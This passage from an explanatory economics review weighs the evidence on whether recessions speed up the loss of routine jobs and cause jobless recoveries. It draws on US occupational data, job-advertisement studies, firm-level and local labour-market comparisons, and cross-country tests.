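The missing rebound is therefore stronger evidence than the 88%. The losses of 1970, 1975 and 1982 were cyclical, since the jobs came back. After the three later recessions, routine employment kept falling by roughly 1% a year for two years. That is about its average rate of decline since 1990, so the long-run decline seems to have continued with no rebound to offset it.

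But when employment doesn't appear to rebound, the lost jobs may still be returning slowly. In the second row of the table, the 50 jobs return at 10 a year while technology removes 10 a year. Employment falls in the recession and then stays flat, which looks like a permanent drop even though all the cyclical losses reverse.

Some of this seems to have happened after 2009. If routine employment had a steady underlying decline of about 1 log point a year, the 2007–09 recession reduced it by about another 11. Over the next eight and a half years, the underlying decline alone would have removed 9 more, but routine employment fell by only 4, so about 5 of the 11 log points came back. Either the rest of the loss was permanent or the underlying decline had become steeper. Retirement probably also explains some of the remaining loss, because the figures are shares of the population aged 16 and over,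 which was ageing.

A slow rebound explains the late 1990s less well. Total employment per head had returned to its pre-recession level by 1996, but routine employment stayed about flat until 2001. A steady decline of 1% a year would have removed about 5% of routine jobs in those five years. Firms may have been putting off cuts, as acceleration implies. Or an unusually strong boom may have created enough routine jobs to replace those that technology was removing, which is closer to unmasking.

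### Total employment if routine jobs had come back

Jaimovich and Siu calculated how total employment would have moved if routine jobs had recovered after later recessions as they did after earlier ones. They took the average path of routine employment over the 24 months after the 1970, 1975 and 1982 recessions. For each later recession, they scaled this path to match the actual fall in routine employment in the first five months after the recession, then added the actual number of non-routine jobs.

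In this *counterfactual*, a calculation of what would have happened under different conditions, total employment begins to rise 5 months after the recessions that ended in 1991 and 2001, and 7 months after the one that ended in 2009. The actual times were 17, 23 and 23 months. Employment returns to its level at the end of each recession within 10, 10 and 18 months, compared with the actual 31, 55 and 76. Jaimovich and Siu also tried the reverse, giving non-routine jobs their old pattern and routine jobs their actual one, and found no clear recovery in any of the three cases.

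This accounting exercise identifies the jobs whose failure to return held down total employment, but it would give the same result whether software, foreign competition or weak demand had kept them from returning. It also leaves part of the 2009 episode unexplained, since non-routine employment itself fell by 1.8% in the 16 months after that recession.

### Checks for industry, education and geography

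Routine jobs are common in manufacturing and construction, which suffer badly in most recessions, so the result could reflect how those two industries behave. Jaimovich and Siu find that manufacturing accounts for only 37% of the routine jobs lost since 1990, and routine employment per head still fell by 22 log points in the rest of the economy. They also recalculated total employment as if manufacturing had recovered the way it did after earlier recessions. In that calculation, employment took 23 months rather than 31 to return to its level at the end of the 1991 recession. Two years after the recessions that ended in 2001 and 2009, it was still below its level when the recession ended. Construction accounts for 6% of the routine jobs lost, and the same recalculation for construction makes almost no difference.

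Employment also fell more in routine jobs than in non-routine jobs among workers with the same level of education, so the result doesn't seem to come only from less educated workers losing more jobs in recessions and becoming a smaller part of the workforce. Among high-school graduates, employment per head in routine jobs fell by 3.6%, 4.0% and 13.2% in the three later recessions, while in non-routine jobs it fell by less than 1% each time. Among people with some college education but no degree, employment per head since 1990 has risen by 24% in non-routine jobs and fallen by 7% in routine ones.

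The check on individual states compares 1982 with 2009. In the median state that had a recession in 1982, employment per head regained 156% of its loss within two years. After 2009, the median state lost a further amount equal to a quarter of its recession loss, and no state returned to its earlier peak. Routine jobs followed the same pattern. The national figures therefore do not depend on a few large states, but comparing two dates cannot separate the decline of routine work from other changes over the period. A comparison between states is more useful here. Jaimovich and Siu cite Burger and Schwartz (2018), who found that a jobless recovery was more likely in states where routine jobs' share of employment was already falling faster.

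The result also holds under other definitions of routine work, including one that leaves out construction jobs. Clerical and sales jobs show the steps on their own, and so do manual jobs.

### Letting the data sort the occupations

In *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015) used a statistical model to sort 21 groups of occupations into two clusters, based only on how their quarterly employment rose and fell from 1976 to 2013. They did not decide in advance which jobs were routine or give the model information about the tasks involved.

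One cluster contained machine operators, construction trades, transport workers, mechanics, sales staff and administrative support. The other contained managers, professionals and most service jobs. This split is close to the usual division between routine and non-routine work. Food service workers fell narrowly into the routine cluster, and miners and other extraction workers into the non-routine one.

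The model also allowed each cluster's average growth to change once during the period, and placed the change at the 1990–91 recession:

| Average growth in employment per head, per quarter | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, expansions | 0.19% | −0.02% |
| Routine, recessions | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Non-routine, expansions | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Non-routine, recessions | 0.38% | 0.27% |

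If a steady decline had begun around 1990, growth in routine jobs should have dropped by about the same amount in expansions and recessions. Instead, it dropped by about 0.2 percentage points a quarter in expansions and 0.6 in recessions. This favours the recession-timing hypothesis over a steady decline, though some of the difference may only reflect how severe the 2007–09 recession was.

Gaggl and Kaufmann then asked how employment would have recovered without the change. When they ignored shocks specific to single occupations, employment took less than two years to return to its level when each recession ended. When they included those shocks and removed only the change in routine jobs, the recovery took at least two years, and more than three after 2009. Removing the change in both clusters shortened the recoveries from the three recessions to 5, 6 and 10 quarters. So the decline of routine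 work accounts for less of the delay in their calculation than in Jaimovich and Siu's. Slower growth in non-routine jobs also matters, and a theory about machines replacing routine workers does not explain that slowdown.

### Weak demand as a rival explanation

Foote and Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, reached a different conclusion about the same recessions. They found that workers at all skill levels suffer together in recessions, and that highly skilled workers suffered especially in the two most recent ones. They also found that unemployed middle-skill workers were no more likely in recessions than in booms to leave the labour force, or to move into high-skill or low-skill jobs.

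That second result fits poorly with the model by Kopytov and colleagues, in which workers adjust faster during downturns. It is weaker evidence against the idea that employers abolish jobs in recessions, because an employer can abolish a clerk's job while the clerk keeps looking for clerical work.

In reply to the first result, Gaggl and Kaufmann say that an early version of Foote and Ryan's paper sorted workers by industry and skill, and found that one economy-wide factor explained much more of the movement in employment than anything specific to those groups. When Gaggl and Kaufmann group workers by occupation instead, two clusters of occupations explain about 60% of the variation, even though their model allows for recessions that affect everyone. The disagreement may be partly about labels, since a fall in demand that hits every employer but mostly eliminates routine jobs could count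 as an economy-wide shock in one analysis and as polarization in the other.

Galí and colleagues raise a more basic objection, denying that employment lagged behind output at all. In the year after recessions before 1990, employment grew by an average of 2.5% and GDP by 7.6%. After the three later recessions, employment fell by 0.1% and GDP grew by 2.6%. If firms had been meeting demand with fewer people, output per worker should have grown faster than in the earlier recoveries. Instead it grew more slowly, by 2.7% in the first year compared with about 5% before.

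They also tested Okun's law, the rule of thumb that unemployment falls when GDP grows quickly. Before 1990, an extra percentage point of quarterly GDP growth lowered unemployment by 0.27 points. Afterwards the estimate was 0.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This test could miss part of a jobless recovery, because unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work. Siu and Jaimovich point out that the share of adults outside the labour force rose from 34.4% to 37.3% between June 2009 and December 2014. The comparison of output per worker does not have this problem.

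Galí and colleagues used an estimated model of the economy to study why recoveries became slower after 1990. They attributed most of the change to demand, which supported earlier recoveries and held back later ones, and they saw no fundamental reason for the later recoveries to be slow.

Jaimovich and Siu answer that job growth after a recession means little unless it is compared with the jobs lost during it. An economy that loses 5% of its jobs and regains 5% has recovered as fully as one that loses 1% and regains 1%, although employment grew five times as much in the first. They applied this comparison to the same 11 American recessions. Before 1990, employment per head regained on average 41% of its loss within a year; after 1990, it fell by a further 45% of the loss. Output per head regained 194% of its loss before 1990 and 176% after, so by this measure only the recovery in employment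 changed much.

This reply has two weaknesses. Galí and colleagues found that GDP fell by an average of 1.85% in recessions before 1990 and 1.92% in those after, so dividing by the loss should make little difference. The 176% is also an average of only three recessions, with a standard deviation of 208 percentage points. The mild recession of 2001 probably accounts for most of that average, because a small fall in output is easy to regain several times over.

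Weak demand therefore probably explains much of the slow growth in total employment. It explains less convincingly why routine jobs in particular disappeared. Routine jobs have always been the most sensitive to demand, so they should recover last when demand is weak. But by the end of 2017 they had still not recovered, after more than eight years of economic growth, while non-routine employment had grown.

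Total employment may also have recovered more slowly for a reason unrelated to machines or demand. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), in *Women, Wealth Effects, and Slow Recoveries*, found that the slowdown came entirely from women's employment. For decades women had been moving into paid work, which made recoveries look strong, but their employment grew more slowly as their employment rate approached men's. They estimate that this slower growth explains 60 to 75% of the slowdown in recoveries. It doesn't explain the shift between occupations, but it means that the loss of routine jobs accounts for much less of the jobless recovery. The two explanations may overlap, since women held most clerical jobs.

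Jaimovich and Siu acknowledge that in other rich countries, industries with more routine work did not recover more slowly, and they call for further study. This evidence also makes it harder to attribute slow recoveries to automation alone.

### Computers, productivity and jobs from 2001 to 2003

The 2001 recession and its aftermath resemble the recession-timing hypothesis more closely than any other US episode. Firms had spent heavily on computers and communications equipment in the late 1990s. Gordon (2002) argued in *Hi-tech Innovation and Productivity Growth* that this boom could not have lasted. Productivity growth rose when the boom ended. Output per hour grew by 2.56% a year from 1995 to mid-2000, according to Gordon (2003) in *Issues in the Interpretation of the Productivity Boom and IT Investment Slump*, and by 3.4% a year over the next three years.

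This was puzzling because economists had credited the earlier gains to investment in computers, and that investment had just collapsed. A year later, Gordon (2004) still treated it as an open question in *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*. When productivity grows 3.4% a year, output has to grow as fast to keep total hours of work from falling. In the two years after the recession, employment per head fell by another 1.5%. Routine employment fell by about 3%, while non-routine employment was roughly flat.

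According to the recession-timing hypothesis, firms bought the computers during the boom and reorganised around them only once sales weakened. The recession would have sped up the use of equipment that firms already owned, so productivity could rise while investment fell.

Several other explanations fit the same figures. Installing new systems takes staff time, so measured productivity can rise when firms stop installing them, even if nobody reorganises anything. Employers unsure about the recovery may have asked existing staff to do more before they risked hiring. But that caution should have faded as the expansion went on, and total employment per head still had not returned to its pre-recession level when the next recession began. Falling profits may have pushed managers to cut costs in ways that had little to do with computers. Some of the lost jobs were also at firms that made and installed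 the equipment, and these could have disappeared without automation when the investment boom ended.

Trade with China is another possible cause. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, a month after the recession ended, and its exports to the United States grew rapidly. Imports can replace assembly workers just as robots can, and Gaggl and Kaufmann note that economists attribute polarization to work moving abroad as well as to computers. When a factory closes because of Chinese competition, its routine jobs are permanently lost, so the closure would look the same as automation in Jaimovich and Siu's data.

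Trade is a weaker explanation for the whole episode. It hit manufacturing hardest, but even if manufacturing had recovered from the 2001 recession as it had from earlier ones, total employment would still have been lower two years after the recession ended than when it ended. Clerical and sales jobs also fell, and most of that work did not compete with imported goods, although firms could move some of it to call centres and back offices abroad.

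## Evidence from local labour markets and individual firms

New software, Chinese imports and weak demand coincided in the 2000s, so it is hard to tell from national figures which of them removed the routine jobs. Comparing places can separate some of these causes. In 2010, an employer in Las Vegas and one in San Antonio could buy the same software at about the same price and borrow at about the same interest rate, but Las Vegas had been through a far worse recession. Employers in Las Vegas should therefore have changed more than those in San Antonio if recessions push firms to reorganise, and about as much if technology was advancing at a pace unaffected by the recession.

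The same logic applies to comparing firms. Two firms in the same industry face a similar fall in demand, but the one with more routine workers has more to gain from replacing them.

### Job advertisements after the 2007–09 recession

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared American metropolitan areas using online job advertisements. *Routine-biased* technology replaces people in routine tasks and raises demand for the more skilled people who work with it. A firm that automates invoice processing needs fewer people to type in figures and more who can sort out the exceptions. It should then ask for more education and experience when it advertises for office staff.

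The advertisements came from Burning Glass Technologies, whose software collected vacancies from job boards and employers' websites, removed duplicates and recorded what each employer asked for. The data covered 2007 and 2010 to 2015. Burning Glass had none for 2008 and 2009, so Hershbein and Kahn could compare employers' requirements before and after the recession but not follow them during it.

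They then estimated how hard the recession had hit each area by predicting its employment from the industries it had before the recession and from what happened to those industries nationally. They did not use actual job losses because a city might lose jobs when its employers automate, which would confuse the cause with the effect. If employment nationally falls by 20% in construction and grows by 2% in health care, a city with 30% of its workers in construction and the rest in health care has a predicted loss of 4.6%. A city with 5% in construction and the rest in health care has a predicted gain of 0.9%. The size of an area's shock was the drop in its predicted employment growth between 2006 and 2009.

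Hershbein and Kahn compared an area hit harder by the recession than 90% of areas with one hit less hard than 90% of them. After the recession, the share of job advertisements that stated an education requirement rose by about 5 percentage points more in the hard-hit area, or roughly 16% of its 2007 level. The gap was similar for experience requirements. Demand for computer and analytical skills also rose more where the recession had been worse.

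The gap between hard-hit and other areas was still there at the end of 2015, when national unemployment was back to about 5%. This suggests that employers in the hard-hit areas had changed how they worked. But it does not fully fit the idea that the recession only brought forward a change that was coming anyway, because employers in the other areas should then have made the same change a few years later and closed the gap. Either six years was too short for them to catch up, or the recession changed the hard-hit areas permanently.

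Two further results link the higher requirements to technology. Requirements rose more in areas where employers invested more in computers, and listed firms that raised their requirements more also added more capital. The rise was largest in routine-cognitive jobs (clerical, administrative and sales work), and pay in those jobs grew relative to pay in others. This suggests that the remaining workers were doing harder work, since pay should have fallen if employers had simply wanted fewer of them.

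Because of how the shock is measured, some of the difference between areas could reflect longer trends. A city built around factories gets a large predicted shock, but it also faced more competition from China and had more work that robots could do, with or without a recession. The advertisements show whom employers wanted to hire, but not how many people they employed. An insurer that raises its requirements for clerks may be replacing half of them or none. Hershbein and Kahn therefore show that employers restructured more where the recession was worse, which is only part of what the recession-timing hypothesis claims.

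### Higher requirements when applicants are plentiful

A simpler explanation is that employers raise their requirements in a recession because more people apply for each job. An employer with fifty applicants for a receptionist job can insist on a degree without paying extra for it, but drops the requirement when only three people apply. This can happen without any new technology or any change in the receptionist's work.

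Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) also used online vacancies to test this explanation in *Upskilling*. They found that requirements rose more in the states and occupations where the supply of available workers grew more. They estimate that the increase in unemployed workers accounts for 18 to 25% of the national rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010.

In their January 2015 draft, Modestino and colleagues followed 74 middle-skill occupations, such as administrative assistant and security guard, in each state in 2007, 2010 and 2012. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, the share of vacancies in which employers asked for a bachelor's degree rose by 0.5 points, and the share in which they asked for at least two years' experience rose by 0.8 points.

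A recession changes both what employers need and who applies, so the draft also examines a change in the number of applicants that was unrelated to business conditions. Between 2009 and 2012, as the United States withdrew troops from Iraq and later Afghanistan, 150,000 to 250,000 veterans a year rejoined the American labour force. The timing depended on military strategy. Many veterans work as logisticians and few as occupational therapy assistants, and job requirements rose significantly for logisticians but not for therapy assistants. Because the veterans' return did not introduce new technology, this is good evidence that a larger supply of applicants can raise requirements by itself.

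Modestino and colleagues also checked pay in the draft. If employers wanted skilled workers more than before, they should have had to pay more for them. But the draft reports no significant relation between rising requirements and either average pay or the gap between high and low earners in an occupation. This fits poorly with Hershbein and Kahn's finding on clerical pay but doesn't directly contradict it, because Hershbein and Kahn compared pay in routine-cognitive jobs with pay in other kinds of work and followed it for longer.

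If employers raised their requirements because applicants were plentiful, they should lower them when applicants become scarce. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) found this pattern in 82.5 million vacancies from 2010 to 2014. A one-percentage-point fall in local unemployment was associated with a fall of about 0.27 percentage points in the share of vacancies requiring a degree. The shale oil and gas boom provided another test, because drillers competed with other local employers for workers. Requirements also fell in industries that had no part in drilling and sold their products elsewhere, where neither drilling technology nor local spending should have changed the skills employers needed.

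Hershbein and Kahn reply that plentiful applicants cannot easily explain their findings. An employer who raises requirements only because applicants are plentiful has no reason to buy computers at the same time or to raise requirements most for clerks, and should lower them again once unemployment falls. *Downskilling* most directly disputes the finding that higher requirements persisted to 2015, since it concludes that much of the recession's cyclical rise had reversed. The link with investment is harder to dismiss, though it is only a correlation. A firm with ambitious managers might buy computers and hire graduates without either decision causing the other.

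The estimates are consistent with both explanations. Degree requirements rose by 0.5 points for each point that unemployment rose but fell by only 0.27 points for each point that it fell. Taken at face value, these figures mean that if unemployment rose and then fell by the same amount, nearly half of the extra degree requirements would remain. This fraction is rough because the two samples cover different occupations. The size of Hershbein and Kahn's result also suggests that the supply of applicants was not the only cause. At 0.5 points for each point of unemployment, a 5-point gap between areas would require unemployment to have risen by 10 points more in one than in the other, but the national rise from 2007 to 2010 was about 5 points. This comparison is also rough because Hershbein and Kahn counted any stated education requirement, not only degrees.

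Later data suggest that the explanation isn't purely cyclical. Blair and Deming, in *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession*, found that the share of vacancies requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 60% between 2007 and 2019, although workers had become harder to find. But the share grew faster in professional occupations and high-wage cities, and not particularly in clerical work. This may therefore be a different, longer trend than the one Hershbein and Kahn found, and the data don't show that a recession started it.

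Modestino and colleagues cite a survey of 2,200 employers at the end of 2013. In it, 58% said the state of the job market let them hire graduates for work that people with a high-school education used to do, and 55% said they hired more graduates because the skills needed for the jobs had changed.

The supply of applicants matters, but it accounts for at most a quarter of the national rise in job requirements during the recession. Technology may not explain all of the rest. The case that the recession sped up restructuring is fairly strong for clerical and sales work, where Hershbein and Kahn have evidence on investment and pay as well as job requirements.

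### Firms with many routine workers

Researchers who study individual firms can observe jobs and machines directly instead of inferring them from job advertisements. To test the model that treats replacement as an option, Zhang used records of the occupations at individual workplaces to calculate what share of each firm's labour went on routine tasks. Zhang compared firms in the same industry, so that a slump in car making, for example, would affect all the firms being compared.

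Zhang found that in downturns, firms with a higher share of routine labour invested more in machines than their industry peers and cut more of their routine labour. The job cuts alone could reflect weak demand, since any firm short of orders might dismiss clerks or machine operators, and a firm with more of them would naturally dismiss more. But a firm that expected to recall the same people when orders returned would have little reason to invest in machines while sales were weak. Zhang's result therefore fits the hypothesis more closely than anything in the vacancy data, because the same firms cut routine jobs and bought equipment.

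Firms that invest more than their peers in a recession may still invest less than they did before it, because most firms cut investment in a downturn. If a firm with few routine workers cuts its spending on machines by 30%, and a similar firm with many routine workers cuts its spending by 20%, the second has invested more than the first but less than it did in the boom. This pattern would support the idea that weak conditions favour replacing workers, but it would not show a wave of automation in the recession.

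Firms with many routine workers may also differ from their peers in other ways. They may be the older firms in an industry, with worn-out equipment that they would soon have replaced anyway. Such a firm might buy machines in a slump because its old ones were failing, as in Cooper and Haltiwanger's car plants, and lose workers simply because sales were down.

The stock market provides less direct evidence. Zhang found that shares in firms with many routine workers had lower expected returns than shares in their peers. Investors usually accept a lower return on shares that hold their value better in bad times, as the model predicts these will. Share prices can reflect many other differences between firms, so this finding adds only a little support for the model.

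### The housing boom and manufacturing jobs

Neither the vacancy studies nor Zhang's comparison tests unmasking, which requires a boom that hides a decline already under way. The clearest example is the 2000s, when the United States had a housing bubble and lost a large share of its factory jobs.

Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2016), in *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble*, studied people aged 25 to 54, mainly men without a four-year degree. About 85% of these men had jobs from 1980 to 2000, but only 79% did in 2014. Most of the fall came during and just after the 2007–09 recession, although factories had been losing jobs rapidly since about 1999. Growth in construction hid those losses. Construction added three million jobs between the mid-1990s and 2006, and the number of jobs in the two industries together hardly changed between 2000 and 2006.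 When the housing boom ended, construction fell back to its old size and the factory jobs were still gone, so the earlier losses could look like an effect of the recession.

Two national trends that cancel out might do so by coincidence, so Charles and colleagues compared 275 metropolitan areas. For each area *k* they estimated

Δ*E*ₖ = *β*₀ + *β*₁Δ*M*ₖ + *β*₂Δ*H*ₖ + controls + error.

Δ*E* is the change in the share of these men with a job, and Δ*M* is the change in the share working in manufacturing. Δ*H* measures growth in housing demand as the sum of the log changes in house prices and building permits. The controls include the area's population and its share of workers with degrees. Both shocks cover 2000 to 2006, but the change in employment is measured from 2000 to 2006 and again from 2000 to 2012, to show what remained after the bust.

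By 2006, each percentage point of decline in the manufacturing share had lowered the employment rate by 0.47 points. Areas with a housing boom one standard deviation larger (a measure of the typical spread between areas) had employment rates about 1.3 points higher. By 2012, the effect of manufacturing decline had grown to 0.65 points, while the effect of the housing boom was too small to distinguish from zero.

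Multiplying these estimates by the average shock shows how the masking worked in a typical area:

| Change in the employment rate of men aged 25–54 without a four-year degree, in percentage points | 2000–06 | 2000–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of manufacturing decline | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Estimated effect of the housing boom | +1.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Everything else | +1.6 | −0.7 |
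| Actual change | +1.9 | −2.1 |

Employment might drive housing demand rather than the reverse, since new jobs can attract buyers to a town and push up house prices. To guard against this, Charles and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sudden jumps in house prices, which they attribute to speculation, and got similar results.

The housing boom masked manufacturing job losses partly by employing different people in different places. The cities that lost factories were often not the ones that gained building booms. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo found in *Housing Booms, Manufacturing Decline, and Labor Market Outcomes* (2013, revised 2017) that manufacturing decline hurt older men most, while the housing boom did more for younger men, women and immigrants. But some of the same people moved from one industry to the other. Using a survey of 2,161 men who had lost manufacturing jobs,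 Charles and colleagues compared areas with large housing booms and other areas, before and during the boom. The boom raised a displaced man's chance of having found new work by about 9 percentage points, from an average of 69%, and about half of that increase was in construction. It gave these men several years of work, which ended when the housing market collapsed.

These results are strong evidence that a boom can hide a structural decline until a recession. They are weaker evidence that technology causes the decline, because the method, like Jaimovich and Siu's, cannot separate the effects of automation from those of Chinese imports.

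Job losses were already measurable in 2006, before the recession, in places that had lost factories and had no housing boom. If spending on data centres is now hiding a loss of clerical jobs in the same way, employment should already be weakening in towns with many clerks and no data centres under construction.

### From local effects to a national total

The findings of Hershbein and Kahn and of Zhang support acceleration, because firms restructured more where or when conditions were worse. Charles and colleagues' findings support unmasking. Modestino and colleagues describe a cyclical change that requires neither acceleration nor unmasking. None of these comparisons directly measures how many jobs the country lost, because each measures differences between places or firms and leaves out any effect common to all of them.

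A study that only compares competing firms could report a larger effect on employment when fewer jobs are lost overall. Suppose one firm replaces 50 routine workers with machines, lowers its prices and takes customers from a rival, which then lays off 20 people. The difference between the two firms is 30 jobs, but the economy has lost 70. If the changeover instead disrupts the first firm's production, and the rival hires 40 people to fill the missed orders, the difference is 90 jobs but the economy has lost only 10.

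The same thing happens between cities. When a factory town loses jobs, its residents buy fewer cars and holidays, and some of the resulting layoffs happen elsewhere. Comparing the town with other places then understates the damage. Migration can make the comparison overstate it, since a machinist who leaves for a job in another state lowers employment in the town but not in the country as a whole. The longer paper by Charles and colleagues found that areas with more manufacturing decline did lose population. The Federal Reserve also responds to national employment by changing an interest rate that applies everywhere, so a comparison between cities misses any jobs that lower rates save.

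In the equation for the 275 areas, *β*₀ includes anything that affected every area equally, and it forms part of the "everything else" row in the table. From 2000 to 2006, that row was larger than the estimated effect of either shock. The −1.7 points attributed to manufacturing by 2012 is a national effect only if the loss of factories in one area did not affect employment in the others.

Charles and colleagues applied their local estimates to the whole country. For a broader group that includes women and graduates, they attribute roughly 40% of the fall in employment between 2000 and 2012 to manufacturing decline. Most of that effect came before the recession. The decline of manufacturing after 2006 explains only about 12% of the fall in employment from 2006 to 2012. They found that allowing for migration made little difference, and they argue that other effects between areas would, if anything,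 make manufacturing more important. This argument is reasonable, but the 40% figure depends on it, unlike the local estimates.

Hershbein and Kahn's 5-point gap is even harder to convert into a national figure. It compares areas with severe and mild shocks, and no American city escaped the recession entirely. If employers everywhere restructured to some extent, the gap leaves out the restructuring common to all areas. If employers in the milder areas put off restructuring because skilled workers were moving there from the hard-hit ones, the gap overstates the recession's effect. Vacancy data also do not show how many workers each restructured firm no longer employed, so a count of national job losses would need a separate estimate of that number.

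## Tests in other countries and in the 2020 recession

The evidence so far comes from American recessions, mostly the three that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009. These are a poor test of the recession-timing hypothesis because economists used them to develop it. Other rich countries offer a better test. They bought the same computers and also lost middle-wage jobs, so if technology made American recoveries jobless, it should have done the same there. The pandemic recession of 2020 is another test, because it came several years after the hypothesis was proposed.

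### 71 recessions in 17 countries

The largest test is Graetz and Michaels (2017), *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* They followed 28 industries in 17 developed countries, including the United States, through 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011. They counted the two years after each recession as the recovery and tested whether recoveries had changed since 1985.

In the first year after a recession, employment, measured in hours worked, grew 0.3 percentage points less than in earlier recoveries, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GDP growth was 1.1 points lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Output growth therefore fell more than employment growth, which is not the pattern of a jobless recovery.

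Graetz and Michaels then scored each industry by how much routine work its occupations involved. Finance, retail and several kinds of manufacturing scored high, while farming, transport and education scored low. If technology were holding back recoveries, the routine-intensive industries should have done worse after recent recessions than after earlier ones. In the 17 countries together they did not, but in the United States they did:

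| Change after 1985 in the growth of hours worked, in percentage points | All 17 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry, first year after a recession | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Average industry, second year | −0.2 | −2.2 (significant) |
| Extra change in an industry one standard deviation more routine, first year | −0.3 | −2.0 (significant) |
| Extra change in such an industry, second year | +0.2 | −0.7 |

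Industries with many jobs that robots could do, such as car making and electronics, did not have slower employment recoveries after recent recessions either. Graetz and Michaels did find some evidence that industries with more computers and communications equipment added working hours more slowly in the first year after recent recessions, though not in the second. The output of these industries did not lag. This is the only sign in the 17-country data of technology causing a jobless recovery.

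The last test concerned middle-skilled workers, typically people who had finished high school but had no degree. Recessions may have become harsher for them after 1985, but recoveries did not. They also fared no worse during recoveries in routine-intensive industries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same test showed no such effect in the United States, where occupational data show a clear loss of routine jobs.

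### Studies that find weaker recoveries

Jaimovich and Siu reached a different conclusion about 14 western European countries from 1971 to 2012. They used the same measure as for American recessions, the share of lost employment regained within a year. Before 1990 the average was +1.44, so countries regained all the lost jobs and 44% more. After 1990 it was −0.73, so employment fell by a further 73% of the original loss. Output recovered about as strongly after 1990 (+1.51 on average) as before (+1.61).

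If nothing had changed, there would have been a 3.6% chance of a fall in employment recoveries this large. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that recoveries weakened, and a two-sided test would give about 7%. The averages are also sensitive to mild recessions. A country that loses 0.2% of its jobs and then gains 1% scores +5, while one that loses 4% and regains 2% scores +0.5. Their average is +2.75, which looks like a strong recovery even though the second country has regained only half of its lost jobs. Individual scores before 1990 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.18, so a few mild recessions may account for much of the fall.

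Gaggl and Kaufmann also found weaker recoveries in the eight countries outside the United States with enough data. They had no detailed occupational data for these countries, so they used middle-skilled workers' share of employment as a stand-in for routine jobs. They dated the start of job polarization in each country to the year this share peaked. Employment grew more slowly after recessions that followed the peak than after earlier ones. It also grew more slowly relative to GDP, though the change was smaller than in the United States.

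They called this evidence suggestive, which seems right. In Japan and Denmark the peak came only in 2003, so the later period is mostly the global financial crisis and its aftermath. In Austria, another of the eight countries, the middle-skilled share did not fall on average after its supposed peak. Neither this comparison nor Jaimovich and Siu's shows that the jobs that failed to return were the routine ones.

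Occupational data from two countries come closer to showing that. Genz's *Is there a link between job polarization and jobless recoveries in Germany?* used social security records for West Germany and found that 87% of the routine manual jobs lost between 1991 and 2006 disappeared during recessions. Only routine manual jobs had a jobless recovery. Routine office and sales jobs were not disappearing, unlike in the United States. Like the American 88%, the 87% does not show that recessions caused the losses, only that most of them happened during recessions. Genz also does not give the share of those years that Germany spent in recession. If the jobs had disappeared at a steady rate, the same share of the losses would have occurred during recessions.

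*The persistence and nature of the labor reallocation shock* (Steijn, 2024) groups Dutch occupations by pay. During the financial crisis, middle-income jobs fell sharply while low- and high-income jobs gained ground, as the hypothesis predicts.

### How the choice of data changes the answer

Graetz and Michaels counted hours worked, while Jaimovich and Siu counted people employed, which may explain part of their disagreement. Suppose a factory employs 100 people for 40 hours a week. In a slump it dismisses five and cuts everyone else to 32 hours, so total hours fall from 4,000 to 3,040. When orders return, it restores the 40-hour week and hires nobody. Hours rise by 25%, to 3,800, while the number of workers stays at 95. The recovery looks strong when measured in hours but jobless when measured in workers. Many European employers do cut hours in a slump, though neither study tested whether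 this explains the gap between their results.

Industry data can also miss the loss of routine jobs. If a bank replaces ten tellers with ten financial advisers, it has ten fewer routine jobs, but employment in banking is unchanged. Jaimovich and Siu cite research showing that most of the American shift away from routine work happened within industries.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of industry data did show the pattern in the United States. Routine-intensive industries also had slower long-run job growth after 1985 in the United States but not in the other countries, so the other countries had no long decline in those industries for recessions to speed up. Graetz and Michaels checked whether routine-intensive industries recovered worst from recessions in the countries where they had slowed most over the long run, and found no such relationship. This counts against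 the hypothesis, although a comparison of so few countries would probably detect only a strong relationship.

Occupational data may err in the opposite direction. Foote and Ryan found that middle-skill jobs have long been more sensitive to the business cycle, partly because many of them are in volatile industries. German machine operators may have lost their jobs in recessions because export orders collapsed, and Genz's comparison does not separate the effect of the type of job from the effect of the industry.

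| Study | Countries | What it measures | Did employment recoveries weaken? | Link to routine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graetz and Michaels | 17, including the United States | Growth in hours over two years | Slightly, and less than GDP | None outside the United States, apart from computer-intensive industries |
| Jaimovich and Siu | 14 in western Europe | Share of lost employment regained in a year | Yes, while output did not | Not tested |
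| Gaggl and Kaufmann | 8 outside the United States | Growth in employment over two years | Yes, but less than in the United States | Used only to date the change |
| Genz | West Germany | Employment by occupation | Yes, after recessions in the 1990s | Routine manual jobs only |

Splitting the hypothesis into a claim about particular jobs and a claim about total employment makes these results easier to reconcile. Employers may abolish routine jobs mainly in recessions, as the German and Dutch data suggest, while other employers create enough new jobs for total employment to recover normally. The evidence from abroad gives some support to the claim about particular jobs, but much less to the claim that technology slows the recovery of total employment.

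### Why the United States might differ

American employers can dismiss people more cheaply than most European employers can. In the earlier example of a ten-person team, severance costs $30,000 a person, and the firm gains $120,000 by cutting three jobs in a slump. If severance cost more than $70,000 a person, the firm would lose money on the cuts even in a slump. It would wait for people to leave instead, which would spread the job losses over many years.

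The best evidence for this explanation comes from within the United States, where Berger found that the cyclical pattern of productivity changed most in states and industries where unions had weakened most. Germany is harder to explain this way, because German law protects employees from dismissal much more strongly than American law does, yet Genz found that routine manual jobs there disappeared mainly in recessions.

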